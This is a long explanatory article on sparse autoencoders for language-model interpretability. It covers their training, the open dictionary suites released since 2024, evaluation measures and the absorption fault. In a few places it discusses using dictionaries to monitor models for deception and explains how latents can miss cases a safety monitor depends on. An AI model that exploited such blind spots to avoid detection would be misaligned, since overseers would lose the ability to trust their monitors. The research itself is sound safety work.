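# Open sparse autoencoders and the faults outside researchers found in them

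## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it was hoped to find

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a short list of directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then inspect each direction and try to match it to a concept, such as text in Arabic script or strings of DNA letters. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to explain a network by taking apart what it computes. Google DeepMind, the nonprofit EleutherAI and others have published dictionaries, or tools for training them, for models whose weights anyone can download. Researchers outside the large AI companies have used these to look for faults in the method.

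### Directions in place of neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation vector, a list of numbers that holds what the model has computed about that token so far. Researchers often study these vectors in the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. Earlier layers pass information to later ones only through this stream.

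Activation vectors are usually hard to interpret one entry at a time. In the MLP sublayers (the blocks that process each token separately), each entry is the output of one neuron. A few neurons respond to a single recognizable thing, but most do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

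One explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. The paper starts from the hypothesis that a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space, which need not line up with any neuron. The classic evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A space with *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, but the features then interfere somewhat, so that one active feature looks like weak activity in its neighbours. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, because few are then active at once.

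In Elhage and colleagues' simplest experiment, a network had to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When they were rarely active, it stored more of them, at angles to one another. The researchers could verify this because they had made the data and knew the features. No one has a list of the features in a real language model, which makes nearly all the results described below harder to check.

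### Encoder, decoder and loss

If superposition holds, interpreting an activation vector means working out which few directions were added to produce it. In 2023 two groups used sparse autoencoders for this. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied them to the MLP of a one-layer model, while *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also covered the residual stream.

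Let *x* be an activation vector with *n* entries. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the autoencoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}.$$

The encoder turns *x* into *M* non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each number by its own learned direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, and adds up the results to form a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each of the *M* entries is called a latent. Its encoder weights determine when it is nonzero, and its decoder column is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. *M*, the width of the dictionary, is much larger than *n*, the dimension of *x*. Lieberum and colleagues reserve "feature" for the concepts that the language model itself is supposed to represent, since a latent may or may not match one.

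Training adjusts the weights to minimize a loss with two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first part of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes dictionaries that use many latents at once. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active per token. At a fixed width, a lower L0 normally makes reconstructions less accurate. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts, but researchers hope that sparse and accurate reconstructions will turn out to use meaningful directions.

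The early dictionaries set σ to ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalized L1, the sum of the latent activations, because L0 gives no gradient to train on. But L1 also penalizes the size of each activation. This makes activations too small, which researchers call shrinkage. Suppose one latent, with a direction of length 1, has to represent a feature of strength *a*. Minimizing $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ over its activation *f* gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the activation is below the true strength (or zero if the feature is weak).

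*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the *k* largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 at *k*. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) proposed JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. JumpReLU uses L0 itself as the penalty. A step function has no useful gradient either, but the average loss over many activations changes smoothly with the threshold, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate that slope from the values near the threshold.

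### A worked example

Suppose an activation space has two dimensions and a dictionary has three latents, with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ for French text, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ for legal text and $d_3 = (0.6, -0.8)$ for recipes. A token in a French contract might have the activation $x = 3d_1 + 2d_2 = (3, 2)$. If the encoder scores each latent by the dot product of $x$ and the latent's direction, the scores are 3, 2 and $0.6 \times 3 - 0.8 \times 2 = 0.2$. The third score is entirely interference, since the token has nothing to do with recipes.

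| Activation function | Latents | Reconstruction | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | (3, 2, 0.2) | (3.12, 1.84) | 3 | 0.04 |
| ReLU, bias of −0.2 on every latent | (2.8, 1.8, 0) | (2.8, 1.8) | 2 | 0.08 |
| TopK with *k* = 2, or JumpReLU with threshold 0.5 | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2) | 2 | 0 |

Plain ReLU lets the false recipe signal through. Lowering the bias removes it but also makes the other two latents' values too low. A cut-off that zeroes small values and leaves large ones unchanged avoids both problems. Rajamanoharan and colleagues make essentially this argument for JumpReLU.

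### How researchers judge a dictionary

Lieberum and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was no consensus on a reliable measure of sparse autoencoder quality. Researchers combine several measures. The most direct is reconstruction error, often divided by the error of always predicting the average activation. Another is added language-model loss, which is how much worse the model predicts the next token when its activations are replaced with the reconstructions.

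That second number depends heavily on the baseline. Bricken and colleagues compared the damage with that from deleting the MLP's output, and found that their main dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss. Gao and colleagues objected that deletion is so destructive, at least in the residual stream, that even poor dictionaries score well against it. Their dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 scores 98.2% on a measure of this kind, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

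Neither number measures whether a latent means anything, so researchers also read the text on which it fires. In the Anthropic work, a blinded annotator rated latents and neurons on a rubric where scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. Human rating is slow, so most work now relies on automated explanations. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires strongly and writes a short description. A second model uses the description to predict where the latent will fire in other passages.

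These measures can all miss false negatives, cases where a feature is present but the latent that seems to represent it does not fire. Reconstruction, by design, does not detect them. If the worked example had a fourth latent with direction (0.83, 0.55), the direction of *x*, that latent could fire alone at a strength of about 3.6 and rebuild the activation almost perfectly with an L0 of 1. This would lower the loss, even though the French latent would no longer fire on a French token.

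Automated explanations have a different weakness, which comes from how test passages are chosen. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders, scores each explanation on 14 sequences: two on which the latent fires most strongly, two sampled in proportion to its activation, and ten chosen at random. Ten random sequences will seldom contain a rare concept, so the test will rarely reveal that the latent fails to fire on some passages where the concept appears. *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automated interpretation, likewise scores explanations on activating passages against randomly sampled non-activating ones. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that covered every use of "stop" still earned a high score. To catch the error, a test must check whether the unit fires on many passages that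 fit the explanation, which they found extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the judge.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) introduced an easier way to look for misses. The researchers showed a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the latent fire. In a dictionary of about a million latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B model, 1,347 of the latents they tested had explanation scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. The new passages did not seem to be at fault, since human raters judged 79% of the ones that failed to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. Average sensitivity, the share of new passages that make a latent fire, also fell as dictionaries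 grew, from 0.92–0.94 at 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at a million. The test left out latents that stopped firing when their own examples were shortened. It also left out latents that rarely fire, so it provides little evidence about the rare concepts that a safety monitor might care about.

There is also some doubt about what the explanation scores measure. In a test called fuzzing, a model is given passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored results for 500 latents of GPT-2 small and found that the activating passages were nearly always centred on the token where the latent activated most strongly. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the central token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model scorers.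 Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the test's code, and the few items that could show whether the scorers used this shortcut gave no sign that they did. Still, because the shortcut works so well, a high score on such data is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

### The hope for a complete list

Missed cases matter so much because people hoped to use dictionaries to rule out some behaviours entirely. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the ambition to claim that "a model will never lie". Testing cannot establish this because it covers only a sample of inputs, and the worrying behaviour may appear outside that sample. With a complete set of features, one could instead go through the whole list and make claims about everything the model can represent. Olah called the idea vague and highly speculative.

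Elhage and colleagues had already argued that a model that represents the world has to represent unsavoury behaviour too, so the goal would not be to find no "deception" feature. It would be more useful to show that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a computation. Such a claim is only as reliable as the list of features it is based on, since a single missing feature could be the one that matters. Monitoring a model for deception is a more modest use and needs only a latent that fires whenever the relevant feature is present, but Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, point out that an unreliable latent does the most harm in this use.

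Completeness is a much stronger requirement than readability. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) observes that having one clear meaning is a property of a single latent and implies nothing about the dictionary as a whole. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) identifies a further assumption, that a network has one objectively correct decomposition into features and that an SAE can find it.

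Bricken and colleagues took no official position on whether models are really made of features, but they found some evidence that they are. They trained two one-layer models with different random seeds, and a dictionary on each. They then matched each latent in one dictionary to the latent in the other whose activity correlated with it most closely. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons matched the same way. This suggested that the latents reflected more than an accident of one training run.

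### Feature splitting

The same work also reported a complication it called feature splitting. As dictionaries grow, several more specific latents tend to replace a single one. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 had three: one fired mainly on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that encode ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 had many more. Latents could also merge from one size to the next, so the pattern was not a simple tree.

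Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealized set of "true features" that a dictionary of unlimited size would recover. Smaller dictionaries would give a coarser summary of the same set, so on this view the exact width matters little. Another reading is that the fine-grained latents are composites, which training produces because using one latent for "French legal text" is sparser than using one for French and another for legal text. On that reading, a wider dictionary is not necessarily closer to the truth.

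Splitting can be harmless. Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with a capital "L" and a small "l", and a user can easily find both. Splitting was more of a problem with the Arabic-script latent in the Anthropic work. That latent was highly specific, since Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which it fired. In a random sample, though, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a second Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. Bricken and colleagues thought such gaps were rare and interpreted the two latents as detecting Arabic script between them. Anyone who looked only at the first would have missed those instances of the article. Absorption, the first of the faults that outside researchers later documented, involves gaps of this kind that are much harder to notice.

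## The dictionaries that were released

To look for gaps like those in the Arabic latents, a researcher needs a dictionary they can run on text they choose. Before the middle of 2024, few people had one for a capable model. Anthropic had trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had trained them for GPT-4. But both models were closed, and each company had worked at a single layer, according to a comparison in *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024). Independent researchers had trained dictionaries for small models such as GPT-2 small, but most could not afford to train a full set for a modern model.

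### Gemma Scope

On 31 July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a suite of JumpReLU dictionaries for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. The suite covers every layer of the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (2B and 9B), and three layers of the 27B model. In each layer of the two smaller models, the team trained dictionaries on the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream after both.

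The 2B model has 26 layers and the 9B model has 42. Each layer has three sites, and each site has dictionaries of two widths, so the regular part of the suite has (26 + 42) × 3 × 2 = 408 dictionaries. These are nearly all of the "more than 400" in the main release. Each dictionary comes at several sparsity levels, and counting every level separately gives over 2,000. The main release has more than 30 million latents, although Lieberum and colleagues think many of them overlap.

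The team trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens. Training them all took more than a fifth of the computation OpenAI used to train its 2020 model GPT-3. Much of the engineering difficulty was in supplying the data. A sparse autoencoder is so shallow that it processes activation vectors very quickly, and training a single dictionary for the 9B model without delays required reading more than a gibibyte per second from disk. Lieberum and colleagues therefore saved the activations and reused them for every dictionary at the same site. The activations for eight billion tokens took up about 100 tebibytes for one site in one layer of the 9B model, and the whole project filled about 20 pebibytes, or roughly 22,500 terabytes. Even so, they calculated that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them once.

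Google DeepMind published the weights under a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and adapt them if they give credit. The Gemma 2 models have a separate licence.

Most of the suite is for base models, which have not been trained to act as chat assistants. Lieberum and colleagues also trained a few dictionaries on the chat version of the 9B model, and compared them with the base dictionaries on replies that the chat version had written. Substituting reconstructions from the base dictionaries raised the model's loss almost as little as substituting those from the chat dictionaries. The base dictionaries compared less favourably on reconstruction error. Someone studying a chat model could still often start from a dictionary for its base version.

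The team also published a list of open problems, some of which concerned possible flaws in the method itself. These included whether dictionaries really find the "true" concepts in a model, and whether they learn spurious combinations of independent features because doing so increases sparsity.

### Llama Scope and the EleutherAI dictionaries

In October 2024, a group led from Fudan University released Llama Scope, a set of 256 dictionaries for the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The set covers four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, with two dictionary widths (32,000 and 128,000 latents) at each position. Three of the positions match those in Gemma Scope, and the 192 dictionaries there are sparse autoencoders. The 64 at the fourth position are transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP's output from its input. A transcoder therefore approximates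 what the MLP computes, which helps researchers trace circuits.

He and colleagues trained with TopK and then converted the results to a form of JumpReLU, choosing a threshold so that *K* latents fire per token on average. The conversion matters to anyone looking for missed cases, because a latent under TopK can fail to fire if *K* others are stronger on that token, while under a fixed threshold only its own score determines whether it fires. The training text came from SlimPajama, a public collection, and the group released its training code as well as the weights.

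EleutherAI has published several smaller sets. Two of them, *sae-pythia-70m-32k* and *sae-pythia-160m-32k*, are for its own Pythia models with 70 million and 160 million parameters. Each set has a dictionary of 32,768 latents for the output of every MLP, and EleutherAI trained both sets on 8.2 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. The models are tiny by current standards, but a researcher with a modest budget can retrain both the models and their autoencoders.

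For Meta's Llama 3 8B, EleutherAI released dictionaries 32 times as wide as the residual stream, or about 131,000 latents. In the first set, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, one layer's dictionary is a 2.15-gigabyte file, which is much easier to download than to train. The model card of a later set, *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2*, describes an unfinished release in which only the dictionary for layer 24 had been trained on its full 8.5 billion tokens and the others were early checkpoints. Comparisons between layers in that set would therefore partly reflect differences in training length. EleutherAI also trained *sae-llama-3.1-8b-32x* for the next version, Llama 3.1 8B, on text from the same public source, RedPajama v2. Like the first Llama 3 set, it has an MIT licence, which is about as permissive as CC-BY-4.0.

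The organisation's software may have mattered more than any of these weights. Its library, sparsify, trains TopK autoencoders and transcoders on models from the Hugging Face platform, following the recipe of Gao and colleagues with few settings to choose. Unlike most other libraries, according to its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, it computes activations as it needs them and stores none on disk. It can therefore handle large models and datasets without the petabytes of storage that Google DeepMind needed. One example command trains a dictionary for every second layer of Llama 3 8B on a single machine with eight GPUs, using at most 48 gigabytes of memory on each.

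Sparsify has to recompute the activations for every new setting, so it suits a group that wants one dictionary per layer much better than one that wants the same layer at six widths and five sparsity levels. This is probably part of the reason the densest grids of widths and sparsity levels have come from a company that could store its activations.

### Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and later releases

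Google DeepMind announced a successor in December 2025, covering all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dictionaries and transcoders for every layer of each model, in both base and chat versions. Every site in every layer has four dictionaries, one for each combination of two widths and two sparsity levels. Four layers of each model have a wider range of dictionaries, with up to a million latents in the residual stream. The suite also includes crosscoders, which use one set of latents to rebuild the activations of several layers, since a model may spread a single feature across layers. The licence is again CC-BY-4.0. The team changed its training recipe, partly to reduce absorption.

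According to the company's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the team stored about 110 petabytes of data, nearly five times as much as for the first suite, and trained more than a trillion parameters. By then the team had made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, as it acknowledged in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, but it hoped others would find the tools useful.

In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen Team released Qwen-Scope. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) lists 14 groups of weights for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Each group has one dictionary for every layer of a model. The groups contain 544 dictionaries in total, all for the residual stream. Two of the seven models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters.

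The Qwen Team presents the suite mainly as a tool for developing models. In one example, a Qwen3 model answering an English prompt unexpectedly switched to Chinese. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on the faulty reply and found one for Chinese text near the top. When they suppressed it, the model stayed in English. A fix like this only needs a latent that fires on the faulty reply, so its success is weak evidence that the latent would fire on all Chinese text.

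The table compares the four suites that cover at least one model at every layer and come with a technical paper.

| Suite | Source | Language models | Widths | Sparsity levels | Text for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B; three layers of 27B | 16K to 1M | Several per width | Google's own |
| Llama Scope (2024) | He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 32K, 128K | One per width | Public (SlimPajama) |
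| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16K to 1M | Two at every layer, three at four layers | Google's own; public prompts for chat versions |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen Team | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | 32K to 128K | Two per model | Alibaba's own |

Individuals and smaller companies have also released dictionaries, usually for fewer layers. The interpretability company Goodfire published one for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, a model larger than any in the table. In May 2026, Bartosz Cywinski released one for a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model from Allen AI. In June, David Chanin, a maintainer of the SAELens library, released dictionaries for Google's Gemma 4.

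Some of these projects are surprisingly complete for their size. *gemma loupe*, made with sparsify, has a dictionary of 49,152 latents for each of the 35 layers of the small Gemma 4 E2B. Each dictionary was trained on a billion tokens, a quarter as many as the least-trained Gemma Scope dictionaries. Other people build on such releases. *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it* contains dictionaries for a chat model, and their training started from weights that Chanin had trained on the base version.

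### Why a grid of dictionaries helps

A single dictionary is enough to show that a fault exists, but it is much less useful for finding the cause. Suppose a dictionary with a million latents and an L0 of 20 has a French latent that misses a tenth of all French tokens, while the French latent in a dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 150 misses almost none. The cause could be the greater width, the lower L0, or both.

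With a grid of dictionaries, a researcher can compare widths at a fixed sparsity (L0), then compare sparsity levels at a fixed width. Repeating this at other layers shows whether the pattern is limited to one part of the model. If misses become more common with width at every sparsity level and at most layers, the cause is much more likely to be the training method than an accident in one dictionary.

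Lieberum and colleagues built part of Gemma Scope to compare dictionaries of different widths. At layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, they trained residual-stream dictionaries at six widths, doubling each time from about 16,000 latents to about 524,000. They used the same set of values for the sparsity penalty λ at every width. The same λ can produce a different L0 at different widths, but researchers can choose among the λ values to find dictionaries with similar L0. Wider dictionaries reconstructed activations more accurately at a given L0, and their latents mostly fired less often. The less frequent firing is consistent with feature splitting, but it could also mean that the wider dictionaries had added rare concepts.

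The series allows a good but imperfect comparison between widths. The narrowest dictionaries trained on 4 billion tokens and the rest of the series on 8 billion, so the step from 16,000 to 32,000 latents also doubles the training. The training jobs also ran at different speeds while sharing a stream of data, and did not always receive the same activations or receive them in the same order. Lieberum and colleagues accepted this for efficiency. Their dictionaries with a million latents are not part of the series because they used a different range of λ. A trend across all six widths is therefore more convincing than a small difference between neighbouring widths, which is hard to interpret.

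Qwen-Scope is weaker for this purpose. Each of its five ordinary models has dictionaries at L0 values of 50 and 100 but only one width, so users can study the effect of sparsity but not of width. For the two mixture-of-experts models, the dictionaries with 32,000 latents have an L0 of 50 and those with 128,000 have an L0 of 100, so users cannot separate the effects of width and L0 by comparing dictionaries within the suite. Llama Scope has two widths at each position but no range of sparsity levels at either width. Gemma Scope 2 has the most regular design because its dictionaries were trained towards chosen L0 values. At four layers of each model, users can find dictionaries with nominal L0 values of 10, 50 and 150 at each of several widths.

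Dictionaries for every layer also help researchers trace how a model gets from an input to an answer, which requires latents at each stage of the computation. A dictionary for one middle layer covers only one stage.

### SAELens and Neuronpedia

Two shared tools save researchers from writing new software for each suite. One is SAELens, by Bloom and Chanin (2024), a Python library for loading published dictionaries and training new ones. According to the instructions for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the part of Gemma Scope 2 that covers one chat model, users load a dictionary by calling one function with the name of the release and a label that gives the layer, width and sparsity level. Researchers can then run a test written for one dictionary on the others in the release by changing the label.

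SAELens can also train dictionaries on artificial data. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, April 2026) announced the addition of SynthSAEBench, which has about 16,000 synthetic features designed to imitate real ones. Because these features are known, researchers can check latents against them, as in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. How well the results apply to language models depends on how closely the synthetic features resemble real ones.

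Neuronpedia is a website for browsing dictionaries without running any code. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created it. It belongs to Decode Research, as does SAELens, and its funders include Anthropic and Open Philanthropy. Each latent has a page showing the passages on which it fires most strongly, how often it fires, the output tokens it promotes and, usually, an automated explanation. Visitors can enter their own text to see whether the latent responds, or amplify the latent to see how the model's output changes. They can also search over 50 million latents and other directions. Since March 2024, Neuronpedia has hosted an API for running the same queries in bulk.

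The site covers most of the suites described here, including Qwen-Scope and both Gemma Scopes. Many researchers look there first for a latent that matches a concept, but its pages, like automated explanations, rarely show the cases a latent misses. Visitors can find such cases by entering their own text, but only if they think of the right sentence.

### What the suites leave out

Dictionaries are often released without the text they were trained on. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope on text from the same distribution as the training data of the first Gemma models, and the Qwen Team sampled from its in-house pretraining data. Neither collection is public. Outsiders can run these dictionaries on any text, but they cannot retrain one while changing only one setting. They also cannot count how often a concept appeared in the training text, which would help explain why a latent for it is missing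 or unreliable.

The missing training text can matter. When Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on different parts of the Pile, replacing activations with reconstructions did the least harm on formulaic mathematics problems and the most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. They suspected this was because the training text was mostly English, but only someone with access to that text could check. Such explanations are easier to investigate for Llama Scope and the EleutherAI dictionaries, because their text collections are public.

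Suites also seldom include repeated runs. Training a dictionary starts from random weights, and measuring how much they affect the result requires at least two dictionaries that differ only in their starting weights. Gemma Scope used a single random seed, so it has no such pairs. To study this, EleutherAI had to train several dictionaries of its own for one MLP of Pythia 160M, each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, which was practical for a model of that size. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds, but only for one combination of width and L0 in each of its larger sweeps. Its chat dictionaries are not repeats, because the team made them by continuing to train the base ones.

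## Absorption: latents that skip cases they should cover

In Anthropic's dictionary, the latent that fired where the Arabic latent failed to was also plainly about Arabic. Chanin and colleagues, working in the LASR Labs research programme, found a more troublesome kind of gap in Gemma Scope soon after its release. One latent fires on most words that start with "S" but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and someone looking for spelling latents would have little reason to examine it.

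In what Chanin and colleagues call absorption, a specific latent takes over the direction of a more general one, and the general latent then stops firing on the specific cases. A user who reads the general latent's top examples cannot tell which cases it misses.

### Why training opens the gap

Many concepts are nested. Every "short" token starts with "S", and every dog is an animal. The general feature in such a pair is called the parent, and the specific one is called the child. Whenever the child is present, the parent is too.

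Chanin and colleagues first studied such a pair in artificial data. They used four features with perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1 when active. The parent was active on 25% of inputs and each of the others on 5%. The dictionary had four latents, enough for one per feature, so a shortage of latents could not explain any fault.

When the features occurred independently, training recovered all four. The researchers then made the child appear only alongside the parent, still on 5% of inputs. Now the parent's latent fired only when the child was absent, and the child's latent output both features' directions. The two unrelated features were still recovered.

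The training loss explains the change. Let *p* and *c* be the directions of the parent and the child. The input contains *p* alone 20% of the time and *p* + *c* 5% of the time. The paper's proof uses a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and gives the two latents these encoder weights *e* and decoder directions *d*:

$$e_p = p - \delta c, \quad e_c = c, \qquad d_p = p, \quad d_c = c + \delta p.$$

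On *p* alone, the parent's latent has an activation of 1 and the child's latent 0, so the reconstruction is *p*. On *p* + *c*, the parent's latent drops to 1 − δ and the child's latent is at 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,p + (c + \delta p) = p + c,$$

which is exact for every δ. Absorption costs nothing in accuracy, so the sparsity penalty alone decides how much of it there will be.

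| | No absorption | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent alone (20% of inputs) | Parent latent at 1 | Parent latent at 1 |
| Parent with child (5% of inputs) | Both latents at 1 | Child latent at 1.41 |
| Expected L0 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.25 |
| Expected L1 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 | 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The 1.41 comes from a common rule that every decoder direction must have length 1. The vector *p* + *c* has length √2, so the child's latent must fire at about 1.41 to rebuild it. Without the rule, training could reduce the L1 penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. The rule is not part of the proof, where L1 falls to 0.25.

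With the rule in place, the expected L1 is 0.20 + 0.05(1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which falls steadily as δ rises. Training can therefore reach absorption through small steps that each lower the loss. By the end, the parent's latent fires only when the parent is present, but it misses a fifth of the parent's appearances (0.05 out of 0.25).

The proof covers only a perfectly nested pair and one family of weights. In further experiments, Chanin and colleagues loosened these conditions and often found a milder form, partial absorption. When the parent's strength varied, for example, the child's latent could not always add the right amount of *p*, because it adds the two directions in a fixed ratio. The parent's latent made up the difference by firing weakly. It fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone and at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and it did not fire when the parent's strength fell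 to 0.75. In another experiment, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent's latent fired at only 0.67 when both were present.

Absorption does not depend on the L1 penalty either. The researchers saw the same pattern in a BatchTopK dictionary they trained, which has no such penalty and instead keeps a fixed number of latents active per input on average. Because that average is fixed, turning off the parent's latent lets another latent activate, which improves the reconstruction elsewhere.

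### First letters as a test

Finding such gaps in a language model requires a concept whose correct answers are all known. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. They recorded the residual-stream activations at that last word.

As a baseline, they trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the rest. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns from labelled activations, in this case to separate words that start with the letter from words that do not. For each letter, they then picked the latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe's. They repeated this for every Gemma Scope residual-stream dictionary for this model that had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

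They compared latents and probes by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of firings that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases the latent catches). No dictionary matched the probes. Dictionaries with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. The average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. But the best L0 varied by letter, and for rare letters such as "z" it was the lowest available.

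A probe is trained with labels, so some shortfall in the latent's recall was to be expected. Low recall could also have a cause other than absorption, such as a firing threshold set too high. The researchers had to examine individual misses to show that another latent carried the missing information instead.

### The missing "S" in "short"

The main example comes from layer 3, in a dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with "S" and has an F1 of 0.81. In a prompt with several such words, it fired on every one except "short". The model can spell "short", and the probe classifies it correctly, so the information was present in the activation. Latent 1085, which fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, was active on that token instead.

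Latent 1085 also adds the missing "S" direction to the reconstruction. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "S" probe (1 is parallel, 0 is perpendicular), about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly as much of the "S" direction as latent 6510 does.

Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation experiment to test whether the model uses this contribution. They set one latent at a time to zero, added the dictionary's reconstruction error back in so that nothing else changed, and let the model continue from the altered activation. They measured how far the model's raw score for the correct letter exceeded its average score for the other 25. Removing latent 1085 reduced this margin by more than 6, while removing any other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

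Latent 1085 presumably also adds information about the meaning of "short", which might have explained the ablation's effect. To check, the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent's contribution and repeated the ablation. The latent no longer had a significant effect, so its "S" component, rather than the rest of its contribution, was helping the model name the letter.

Together, the two ablations are strong evidence of absorption on this token. They also place the fault in the dictionary, since a simple probe can still read the first letter of "short" from the model's own representation. They do not show how common such cases are.

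### The absorption rate

To count cases across hundreds of dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues turned the example into a procedure:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best single latent and keep adding the next best as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03. Separate latents for capital "L" and small "l" then both count as main latents, which keeps harmless feature splitting out of the results.
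2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200, take a random 200.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those words, using a faster approximation called integrated gradients.
4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025.

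The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter.

The last step is important because a latent can be inactive for reasons other than absorption. In a TopK dictionary, for instance, stronger latents may take its place among the top k. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this rank interference. Such a miss counts as absorption only if another latent supplies the missing direction.

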